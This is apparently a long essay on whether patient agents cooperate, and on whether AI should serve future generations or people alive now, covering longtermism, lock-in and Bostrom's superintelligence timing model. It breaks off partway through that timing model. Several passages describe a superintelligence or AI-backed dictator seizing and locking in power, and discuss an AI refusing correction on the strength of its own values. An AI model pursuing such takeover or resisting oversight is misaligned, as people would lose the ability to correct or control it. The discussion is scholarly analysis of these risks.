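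The example is easy because it assumes certain victory, but conflict can be profitable even between equals. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) studies two adversaries who cannot make binding agreements about arms. They can share a prize peacefully in each round, but each must keep paying for weapons so that the other doesn't take everything. Suppose the prize is 10 a round and each side spends 2 on arms. Peace gives each of them 5 − 2 = 3. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning and half of that round's prize is destroyed, so each can expect 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. In every later round, the winner takes all 10 and needs no weapons, while the loser gets nothing, so each side can expect an average of 5. By fighting, each side therefore gives up 2.5 now and gains 2 in every later round, which is profitable if δ is above about 0.56.

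If the two could trust each other to disarm, peace would also bring 5 a round and neither would have any reason to fight. They fight in this example because guarding against a neighbour would use up resources in every future round, and those losses matter most to whoever looks furthest ahead. McBride and Skaperdas say that their result does not contradict the folk theorem. The threats that normally sustain cooperation are missing, because an eliminated loser can't punish anyone.

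They also tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants chose between a certain payoff from a settlement and the uncertain outcome of a conflict. Participants were more likely to choose conflict when further rounds were more likely, and the difference was clearest when compared with a game that was sure to end after one round. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found a related effect in an experiment on dividing resources when bargaining strength changes over time. A greater likelihood of future rounds led to worse joint outcomes. A side that expects to become weaker has a reason to fight before that happens, because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous later, and the reason is stronger the more the future matters.

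Other experiments are more favourable to Bach's view. Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden let people divide their effort between producing things and taking them from others, and found that repeated interaction considerably reduced the taking. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much early conflict. To do so, players had to make themselves vulnerable and leave a defeated opponent's resources alone. Players in these groups kept interacting after a defeat, so the loser could still respond to mercy. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises the fight-or-share models for assuming that war destroys a fixed share of the prize, however heavily armed the two sides are. If bigger arsenals do more damage, which is surely more realistic, cooperation becomes more likely.

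Patience therefore supports cooperation when both sides would survive a conflict, but can undermine it when one side can win permanently. The second situation is rare between traders but not between states. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the First World War continued long after the trenches had produced a stalemate partly because each side still hoped for lasting dominance. They also point out that people who identify with the distant future of their ethnic group, or with religious salvation, may value the future highly and so be less willing to make peace. This is an interpretation of history, not a measurement of anyone's patience, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking the long view makes people gentle. Similar reasoning underlies the worry that AI systems with long-range goals would seek power.

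People who do not yet exist can't retaliate against anyone who dies before they are born, so a self-interested mortal has nothing to fear from them. An agent that lasts for centuries will meet them and may want their cooperation. But it can also arrange in advance for them to be born too weak to refuse it anything.

### Whether patient agents prevail

Even if patience doesn't make agents kind, patient agents may end up in charge. Ramsey (1928) gave an early version of this argument in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. He imagined families that live forever, each discounting the future at its own constant rate. A family whose rate is below the interest rate saves, and spends a little more each year, while one whose rate is above it runs down its capital and then borrows. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence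 level".

The gap can open quickly. Assume that each household has logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to it when it spends twice as much. A household spending *c* this year values another dollar of spending at 1/*c*. If it saves the dollar at interest rate *r*, it can spend 1 + *r* dollars next year, and it discounts the benefit by δ. It saves until the two are equally valuable:

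1 / *c*₀ = δ(1 + *r*) / *c*₁, so *c*₁ = δ(1 + *r*) *c*₀.

Its spending therefore grows by a factor of δ(1 + *r*) each year. If two households face the same interest rate, one with δ = 0.99 and the other with δ = 0.96, the interest rate cancels out and the patient household's spending grows by a factor of 0.99/0.96, or about 1.031, each year relative to the other's. Over a century, its relative spending grows about 22-fold. With interest at 2.5%, the patient household would be spending about 4.3 times as much as at the start, and the impatient one about a fifth as much. This gap comes from a small difference in δ, without either household taking anything from the other.

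The calculation works only as long as the impatient household has something left to sell or can still borrow. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that if households cannot borrow, there is only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household lives on its wages. This does not prove that an economy will reach that state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, describe versions of Becker's model, with time divided into separate periods, in which wealth keeps fluctuating, including one in which the most patient household repeatedly loses all its capital. When they treated time as continuous, as Ramsey had, they proved that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

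In Becker's steady state, all but the most patient households have no wealth, but they can live on their wages because the owners of capital need workers. They would lose that protection if machines could do all the work more cheaply. The models also assume that property is secure and that each household's patience never changes, whereas real fortunes pass to heirs who may be less patient.

In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a competition among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. Nearly all of them have behaved as if only the short term mattered. Hunting animals plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can make modest plans over a few years. Hanson thinks competition will keep selecting for longer views until competitors that care about the distant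 future and can plan for it dominate.

Hanson admits that this hasn't happened yet. His main evidence, in Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, is that investments have long earned more than the rate of economic growth. A nation or religion with a long view could have saved heavily at those rates and bought a large share of the future cheaply, but none seems to have done so. Very large projects also tend to run late and over budget and to cost more than they are worth, which suggests that people are bad at long plans too. One possible explanation is that we evolved to discount the future by about half per generation, because a child carries half of a parent's genes. That comes to nearly 3% a year if generations are 25 years apart. Hanson leans towards the view that cultures are gradually learning to plan for the long run but have so far managed it in only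 a few areas.

Hanson's examples of successful long-run investment by cultures are not reassuring. He lists winning converts, raising birth rates, gaining prestige and waging war, and thinks cultures favoured these because their own members could not easily steal or mismanage the gains. The competitors he describes want the future to resemble them, which is different from wanting the people who live in it to do well.

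Bach, who compares humanity to a swarm of locusts, told The Inside View that he understands swarming as a prisoner's dilemma. Once enough locusts breed and eat as fast as they can, the rest have to do the same or starve. He said a country that chose to live sustainably would be overtaken by others that did not. If he is right, patient agents can lose to greedy ones and not survive long enough to benefit from their patience, even if they are right about the long term.

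### What selection shows about what is good

If Hanson is right that long views win, that would be a reason to expect patient agents in the future, and perhaps to get on good terms with them. But it would not show that their aims are good, just as the long history of cyanobacteria does not show that AI should serve cyanobacteria.

Hanson does not make this mistake. He welcomes long views because he thinks the worst thing about the present world is that it neglects the future, for example by tolerating avoidable risks of extinction. This is a reasonable value judgment that he adds to his prediction. He also expects that there may still be fights over which direction the future should take. Ordinary humans may never take a long view, so he considers creating organisations free of tight human control and letting competition select the ones that do. He admits that the prospect of powerful entities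 whose preferences differ from those of living people makes him hesitate, but he fears that ruling them out would mean neglecting the future forever.

A better argument for optimism is that selection can favour cooperation itself. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, argues that competition between groups drove the rise of large-scale human cooperation, because groups whose members worked together did better than other groups. This gives some support to Bach's picture of small agents joining to form larger ones. But ProSocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* states, as a general rule of evolution, that a group becomes a well-functioning unit only if selection between groups is strong enough to outweigh the disruptive selection inside it. The cooperation that evolves this way is directed against other groups. If one agent ever came to include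 the whole planet, it would have no rivals, so selection between groups could no longer keep its parts working together or put it at a disadvantage for treating them badly.

### Reputation, stronger agents and many players

Someone who defends Bach's view has several replies, and each restores part of the case for cooperation.

The first is reputation. An agent that destroys one neighbour shows the others what it is like. Suppose the attacker in the fight-or-share example also trades with ten others, each worth 1 a round to it, who would all stop dealing with it after an attack. It would gain 1 a round and lose 10, so attacking would leave it worse off at any level of patience, and the more patient it was, the more the loss would matter to it. Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive* makes a similar point about people. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can freely betray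 their associates, while someone planning for a decade needs to keep them.

This works well between agents that need each other. The witnesses have to survive, learn what happened, object to it and be able to do without the attacker. People still trade with a farmer who has openly slaughtered cattle many times, because they don't object to it. An agent that can defeat all its neighbours, or replace what they supply, has little reason to worry about what they think. Hanson adds that longer horizons should also make people pay more attention to competition, because a disadvantage that hardly matters this year can be fatal over a century.

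Even when no visible neighbour can resist, a powerful agent may have reason to hold back, because it may someday meet a stronger agent that punishes bullies. Bostrom's cosmic host is an elaborate version of this thought. Suppose the earlier agent with δ = 0.99 has an existing share of the territory worth 10 a round, and a stronger agent would take all of it from the next round if it punished the attack. Attacking is still worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment is below about 7%. This threshold rises slightly with patience, to about 9% at δ = 0.999, even though a more patient agent has more future to lose. Patience increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor, while the 20 lost in the fight stays the same. In this example, the size and likelihood of the punishment protect the weak, and an agent that has looked for a long time without meeting anyone stronger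 may consider punishment quite unlikely.

Uncertainty can also start wars. Wolitzky, surveying research on how imperfect information drives conflict, notes, citing Thucydides, that people have regarded uncertainty as a major cause of war since antiquity. McBride and Skaperdas explain that a side can blunder into war by underestimating its opponent, and that both sides have an incentive to misrepresent their strength. An agent that is unsure whether its neighbours will eventually become more powerful may attack them rather than wait to find out.

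When there are many players, an attack may eliminate the victim, but its allies remain and together may be stronger than any one aggressor. This reply seems to me the most promising of the three because it does not depend on the aggressor's fears about beings it has never met.

Each ally would still prefer the others to do the fighting. Fudenberg and Maskin's condition for games with three or more players addresses this by ensuring that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. A group of patient agents can therefore settle on protecting its weakest member, but by the same theorem it can also settle on dividing up that member's surplus, leaving the member barely more than it could get by resisting.

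## The view that AI should serve everyone who will ever live

Longtermists think we have a strong moral reason to treat the people of the year 3000 well, even though self-interest gives us little reason to. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume with chapters by supporters and critics, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, where the long term can mean thousands or even millions of years. An AI built on this view would serve everyone who will ever live, and people alive today would probably be a very small minority of them.

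The argument starts from the idea that people matter equally whenever they live. A builder who hides asbestos in the walls of a school wrongs the children who breathe it in sixty years later, even though none of them had been born when the asbestos went in. Wilkinson writes in *How to neglect the long term* that being born in 2960 instead of 1960 changes neither the moral value of someone's well-being nor the importance of helping them, provided we can help them as easily and predictably. Longtermists add that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that some of our choices will make a lasting difference to them. If so, the effects of those choices on future people can easily outweigh the effects on us, because there are so many more of them.

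### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people there could be. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, that very advanced technology could use the energy of one star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom also made an estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

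Bostrom concluded from this argument that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should above all minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Although the argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible, he held that utilitarians should accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, because extinction would forfeit the whole future and a delay only a tiny part of it. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. He added that people who care only about those who already exist would have to give speed more weight, a point he returned to in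 his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

On a person-affecting view, however, the 10³⁸ people who never come to exist are no loss.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that in the most important decisions people face today, an option can come close to the best overall only if it also comes close to the best for the far future, and that such options do much more good there than in the near future. They add to this claim about value a claim about duty, that we ought to choose such options. The far future, as they define it, begins surprisingly late, perhaps a century from now. They have in mind decisions such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate picks, and they leave open whether the same holds for smaller ones.

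Greaves and MacAskill estimate that if humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years as mammal species often do, and has ten billion lives a century, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. If biological humans settled the Milky Way, the number would be about 10³⁶. The expected number of future people depends heavily on the largest possibilities. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider too low if anything, and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who are skeptical of space settlement.

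For comparison they use bednets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then make the following calculation for AI:

- The chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%.
- Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes, so it would lower the risk by 0.001%, or one part in 100,000.
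- There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by one part in a trillion (10⁻¹²).
- With 10²⁴ future people, that is worth a trillion lives. With 10¹⁴ it is worth 100.

They made similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids. The table gives the expected lives saved per $100.

| | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing AI catastrophe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
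| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, only AI does better than bednets. So unless we count on settling space or creating digital minds, the case for strong longtermism depends on the AI figures. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for these. They based the 0.1% on surveys in which experts gave much higher numbers, and the 1% is their own judgment. If both the risk and the share that $1 billion could prevent were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives in the last column, fewer than bednets would save. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable, but nobody can measure either number.

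AI also matters to their argument apart from the risk of extinction. The case for preventing extinction is much weaker on person-affecting views. But a superintelligence that took over, or a dictator who used one, might rule a very large population for a very long time. Many people would then exist whatever we did, and our choices would affect how well they lived. Most theories of population ethics imply that improving those lives is good. The exceptions are strict person-affecting views on which two futures with different people in them cannot be compared.

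An AI that served everyone who will ever live could act against the interests of people alive today. For example, a government might ask such an AI how to spend $1 billion. Spending it on bednets would save about 250,000 people, while spending it on AI safety would be worth a billion lives on the lowest population estimate. The AI would therefore recommend AI safety, and 250,000 people would die of malaria. It could not tell the government which people, if any, the money had saved.

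### Beyond survival

Preventing extinction would be only part of such an AI's job. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good the future is if we survive, as a percentage of the best future we could feasibly reach.

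In his illustration, MacAskill assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2%. Making the future perfect if we survive would raise its value from 10% to 100% with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. These figures are close to his own views, though he expects flourishing to be harder to improve and says only that survival and flourishing are roughly similar in importance.

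The ratio of 36 depends heavily on the 10% figure. If the default future were 60% as good as possible, the ratio would be less than 3. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a low estimate in the essay *No Easy Eutopia*, where a eutopia is a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a post introducing the essay, such futures are a very narrow target, and society could miss most of the value in subtle ways. For example, a peaceful and wealthy civilisation might depend on the work of digital minds that suffer without anyone noticing. But MacAskill also thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so any estimate of how far short we will fall is very uncertain.

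This ignorance affects what the AI should do. MacAskill thinks committing ourselves now to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake. He wants the world to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards very good outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. His proposals include preventing autocracy, making commitments explicitly temporary and using AI to help people deliberate. If several countries asked an AI to draft a treaty dividing up the asteroids, it might suggest that the treaty expire after thirty years so that later generations could renegotiate it.

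MacAskill also wants advanced AI to be "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI that only obeyed would help whoever controlled it do anything they wanted, including set up a permanent dictatorship. An AI with its own values might refuse, but it could also be wrong about what is good, and people would then depend on it to accept correction.

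Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not justify an AI seizing power for the sake of future generations, because their claim about duty covers only choices that break no serious moral rule. They deny, for example, that the benefits of democracy justified the guillotine in revolutionary France. They think there is almost always a way to do about as much good for the future without breaking such a rule. But this restraint comes from the moral rules rather than the claim about value, so an AI that had learned only to maximise the welfare of everyone who will ever live would lack it.

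### Effects that fade

All of this assumes that we can predict how our actions will affect the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill consider what longtermists would have done in the Middle Ages. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they would not have thought of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we have to act on our best present estimates, and that the possibility that we have missed some options does not show that the ones we know of are bad. This is a fair reply, but medieval longtermists could also have used it to defend their choices.

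The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled the problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In his model, an intervention raises the probability that the world is in a good state, such as one in which humanity exists. Each year there is a probability *r* that an unrelated event cancels the difference. For example, if we prevent an extinction in 2050, another disaster may kill everyone in 2300 anyway. If we fail to prevent it, another intelligent species may eventually evolve and build an equally good civilisation. If *r* is constant, the difference lasts 1/*r* years on average, which is a hundred years if *r* is 1% and a million years if *r* is one in a million.

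We can put Greaves and MacAskill's figures into this model. With ten billion lives a century, a year of human existence contains the equivalent of 100 million lives. Spending $100 on AI safety lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², so its value in lives is

10⁻¹² × 10⁸ / *r* = 0.0001 / *r*.

This is more than the 0.025 lives that bednets save only if *r* is below 0.4% a year, so the effect has to last more than 250 years on average. Pandemic preparation lowers the risk much less per dollar, so its effect has to last about 1.4 million years. A very small yearly chance of cancellation is enough to defeat the case for pandemic preparation, but not for AI safety, if the AI figures are right.

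Tarsney also considered a civilisation that spreads through space. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of the time since it set out, so later years are worth much more than earlier ones. If the spread continues indefinitely, the expected value is proportional to 1/*r*⁴ instead of 1/*r*, so halving *r* multiplies that value by sixteen instead of two.

He concluded that longtermist interventions do well in the model if we are willing to maximise expected value, but that on some views about the world, they do so only because of tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. Someone might be 99% sure that *r* is 1% a year and think there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. For this person, the expected duration of an effect is about 10,100 years, and 99% of that comes from the small chance of the lower rate.

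### A future that may be short

Many longtermists think the risk of extinction is high and see this as a reason to work on reducing it. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad pointed out that high risk can make this work less valuable, because people we save this century may die in a catastrophe in the next one.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century has the same risk of extinction, *q*. The expected value of the future is

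*v*(1 − *q*) + *v*(1 − *q*)² + … = *v*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

If *q* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*. Removing all of this century's risk, but leaving later risks unchanged, raises its value to 5*v*. If *q* is 1%, the value rises from 99*v* to 100*v*. Whatever the risk is, removing it for one century adds exactly one century's worth of value. At ten billion lives a century, this benefit is enormous, but it is 100 trillion times smaller than 10²⁴ lives.

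The model assumes the risk never changes. Longtermists usually believe we live in an unusually dangerous time and that humanity will be much safer if it survives this period. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the future beyond this century would be worth about a million times *v*, the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% would then be worth about 100,000*v*, compared with half of *v* if the risk in later centuries stayed at 20%.

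The case for astronomical value depends on a very large and permanent fall in risk. For humanity to have even a one in a thousand chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk would have to be below 0.7 in a million per century. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and many pandemics. It would be less useful against a hostile AI, which could travel to the same planets, so longtermists need some other reason to expect lasting safety.

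Thorstad (2026) also questions the risk itself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows AI systems would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he still would not rob a bank. He adds that if the main arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, so is the case for longtermism, because many longtermists think AI is the greatest such risk this century. This objection is especially damaging to anyone who relies on the lowest population estimate, on which AI was the only cause that did better than bednets.

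### How AI could make institutions last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offered a possible answer to both problems in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values exactly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. If lock-in is possible, our influence on what gets locked in would not fade.

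Human institutions have never managed to serve everyone who will ever live. Greaves and MacAskill note that King's School in Canterbury dates from 597, and that with a 2% chance of closing each year, it would almost certainly have closed by now. But a school can stay open for fourteen centuries while its teachers come to believe things that would have horrified its founders. An institution's members die, and their successors want something else or read the founding documents differently.

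An AI's values are data, and computers can copy data without loss. An institution might keep three copies and regularly compare them. If each copy independently has a one in a million chance of an error at a given place before the next check, the chance that at least two copies are wrong there is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further, and keeping them far apart would protect the data from earthquakes and wars.

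Even with an intact record of the original values, it can be unclear what they imply in a new situation, as when judges apply eighteenth-century constitutions to the internet. The institution could therefore also preserve the original AI, or a digital emulation of a founder's brain. When a hard case came up, it could start a fresh copy, explain what had happened since and ask for a decision. The copy's values would not have drifted, because it would not have lived through the intervening centuries. Other AIs could carry out the decision and watch each other for signs of disloyalty.

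Greaves and MacAskill describe how a dictator might use AI to keep power. A country that was well ahead in superintelligence might conquer the world, and its leader could use AI police to prevent rebellions and an AI army to rule out a coup. Before dying, the leader could hand control to an AI with the same goals, which would not age and could copy itself.

Lock-in has several preconditions. Somebody has to build AGI with lasting aims, whether by design or by accident. The institution has to be so dominant that no rival can overthrow it, or everyone has to agree to it. It also has to want to keep its values the same, since an institution that could preserve them for a million years could also decide to revise them. And there must be no interference from a stronger civilisation elsewhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that lock-in would be feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying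 it will happen.

Even if it does happen, longtermists have to know how to influence it for the better. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. They are plausibly right about research that stops AI systems from taking over. They are less clearly right about research that makes AI reliably obedient, because a dictator who wanted to rule for ever would need obedient AI.

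The reply to Tarsney and Thorstad relies on an institution that nobody can challenge. Such an institution would make effects last and might keep the risk of extinction close to zero, but it is also what longtermists have most reason to fear. If its founders made a moral mistake, the copies would preserve it, and the people of the year 3000 could not correct it. Someone who wants AI to serve those people therefore has a strong reason to oppose early lock-in, even of values that seem excellent today.

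### Tiny chances of enormous value

Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it always prefers the gamble when the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

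They reply that the probabilities are not so small at the level of a whole society. The one in 100,000 chance that $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe is larger than the risks that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets to avoid. They admit that this reply is weaker for an individual donor, whose $10,000 might reduce the risk by one in ten billion.

The other reply is that every alternative has strange consequences too. Beckstead and Thomas imagined a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed, fairly large benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning and a much bigger prize. Accepting every step leads to a minuscule chance of an immense prize, but stopping at any point means refusing to give up a tiny amount of probability for a prize as large as you like, which also seems unreasonable.

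Both replies were written with human decision makers in mind, and people can use common sense to reject a calculation's absurd result. An AI that strictly maximised expected value would be easier to exploit. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, any action that it thought had a one in a quadrillion chance of saving the future would be worth as much as saving a billion lives. Someone could tell it that, according to an ancient prophecy, it must hand over the contents of a bank to save the future. Unless the AI gave this claim a probability well below one in a quadrillion, it would judge the money worth giving up. It would also have to estimate, just as precisely, the chance that obeying would make things worse. No one can make such estimates reliably, so developers would have good reason to limit how far tiny probabilities can influence an AI, even though there is no agreed theory of where to set the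 limit.

### Whether we have to make the future go best

Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that we have a duty to do what is best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to do something close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries they could normally enjoy.

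In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects a related principle, that high stakes make personal freedoms and moral rules insignificant and oblige us to do whatever is best. Part of his argument relies on the nonidentity problem. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, raising future well-being may be the best thing we can do but not a duty, because if different people are born as a result, no particular person is better off.

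Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would also imply that governments need not act on climate change, when they clearly should. Climate policy also changes who is born, and most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who do not exist yet. Many people will find this reply persuasive. It shows that we have some duties to future people whose identities depend on us, but not how demanding those duties are.

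Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues against a duty to do the best we can for the future in "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, and in a 2026 talk, *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best*. She emphasises that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to provide a benefit. For example, a company that buries chemicals that will poison a river in 2500 wrongs the people who will drink from it, but a company that builds a factory when it could have paid for a beautiful park in 2500 has probably wronged nobody living then.

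This distinction would make an AI much less demanding. The AI would refuse to help the company bury the chemicals, but it would not tell a government to take money from malaria patients to increase the number of happy people in other galaxies. The distinction would still give AI developers strict duties, because a developer that releases a dangerous AI causes a disaster, while astronomers who fail to look for asteroids only fail to prevent one. So someone can reject strong longtermism and still think it is gravely wrong to build AI that might harm future generations, without relying on huge estimates of how many people will live.

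### Caring by degrees

Longtermism also assumes that we should care as much about people of the distant future as about our contemporaries. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that doing so would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, though he thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now. His reasons concern human lives, so they don't obviously apply to an AI, which might have no friends or home town to neglect.

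Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wants AI to have attachments of this kind. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should care about others to the degree that they carry its own "pattern", meaning the memories, values, relationships and projects that make it who it is. The agent multiplies each individual's well-being by a connectedness score between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

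*S* = Σ *c* · *w*.

A complete egoist gives itself a score of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone a score of 1. Hendrycks suggests something in between, dividing the credit for each piece of information among all who carry it. If an AI's pattern consists of 1,000 equally informative pieces and one of them is a memory shared only with a user called Ana, that memory adds 0.0005 to Ana's score. A piece that a billion people carry adds only a trillionth to each person's score. An AI with a long private history with particular people would therefore have its own reason to protect them. A public official, human or AI, would apply the same formula to the pattern of the whole community.

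When credit is shared this way, all the scores at any one time add up to at most 1, so a population of 10²⁴ counts for no more than a population of ten billion if everyone is equally happy. This removes the huge numbers from the longtermist argument, and Hendrycks uses it to explain why we should not replace humanity with a hundred trillion barely contented AIs. But the same limit applies to suffering, so if everyone were in equal agony, a billion victims would count for no more than a thousand who carried the same pattern between them, which is very hard to accept. Hendrycks allows that there may be better ways to measure connectedness.

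He also suggests that future people could reward or punish us after all. Future societies might be able to reconstruct people from brain scans, letters and other records, and they could refuse to revive anyone who had recklessly endangered civilisation. Each generation would have a reason to honour the arrangement because it would depend on its own successors. This would give even a selfish person a stake in the distant future if such reconstruction were possible and they regarded the reconstructed person as themselves, though neither is certain.

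Hendrycks thinks connectedness fades with time, so an AI would give less weight to the distant future without anyone choosing a discount rate. He relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that a chain of copies cannot gain information about the original. But the theorem does not determine how quickly information is lost, and it allows for no loss at all. An institution that kept error-corrected copies could preserve its pattern almost perfectly for a million years. An AI that followed Hendrycks's formula would then give the far future nearly as much weight as the present, provided the people living then still carried its pattern, and so it would have a reason to make sure they did.

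## The view that AI should serve the people alive now

Many people find it hard to accept that an AI might let living people die of malaria for the sake of people who don't exist yet. They think the people alive when an AI is built have the first claim on it.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defended this view on LessWrong in a discussion of Bostrom's paper on when to build superintelligence. He argued that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people, including his readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. If their interests are weighed against those of more than 10²³ potential people, he said, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing. He would reject a moral view with that result even if he thought AI was riskier than he does. But he admitted that his case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low.

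Another participant replied that delaying a cure only withholds a benefit, and that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't harmed anyone. Barnett answered that a pause is different because the government would forcibly stop people who want to develop the cure, like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. This is a good answer if the surgeon endangers nobody else. But if the surgeon's equipment had a one in five chance of blowing up the hospital, the other patients could reasonably stop the operation. Whether a pause harms people therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much they stand to gain from taking it.

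Bostrom tried to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He used only the person-affecting view and left the impersonal view for later work, which surprised many readers who remembered his case for long delays in "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where moral theories each have a share of the votes.

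### A risky operation

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics of AI development make. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill them before long. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century. He expects that a superintelligence on our side could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

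His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

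(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence only gave survivors 60 more years of life instead of 40, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold for a gain in quality-adjusted life expectancy would be 67%.

Bostrom says the model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He included the model because some opponents of AI had suggested that much lower risks would shorten our lives on average. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later, when it is safer.

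### How long to wait

In the timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *p*(*t*) the risk of catastrophe at time *t*, a person alive today can expect to live another

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) / *m*₁

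years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

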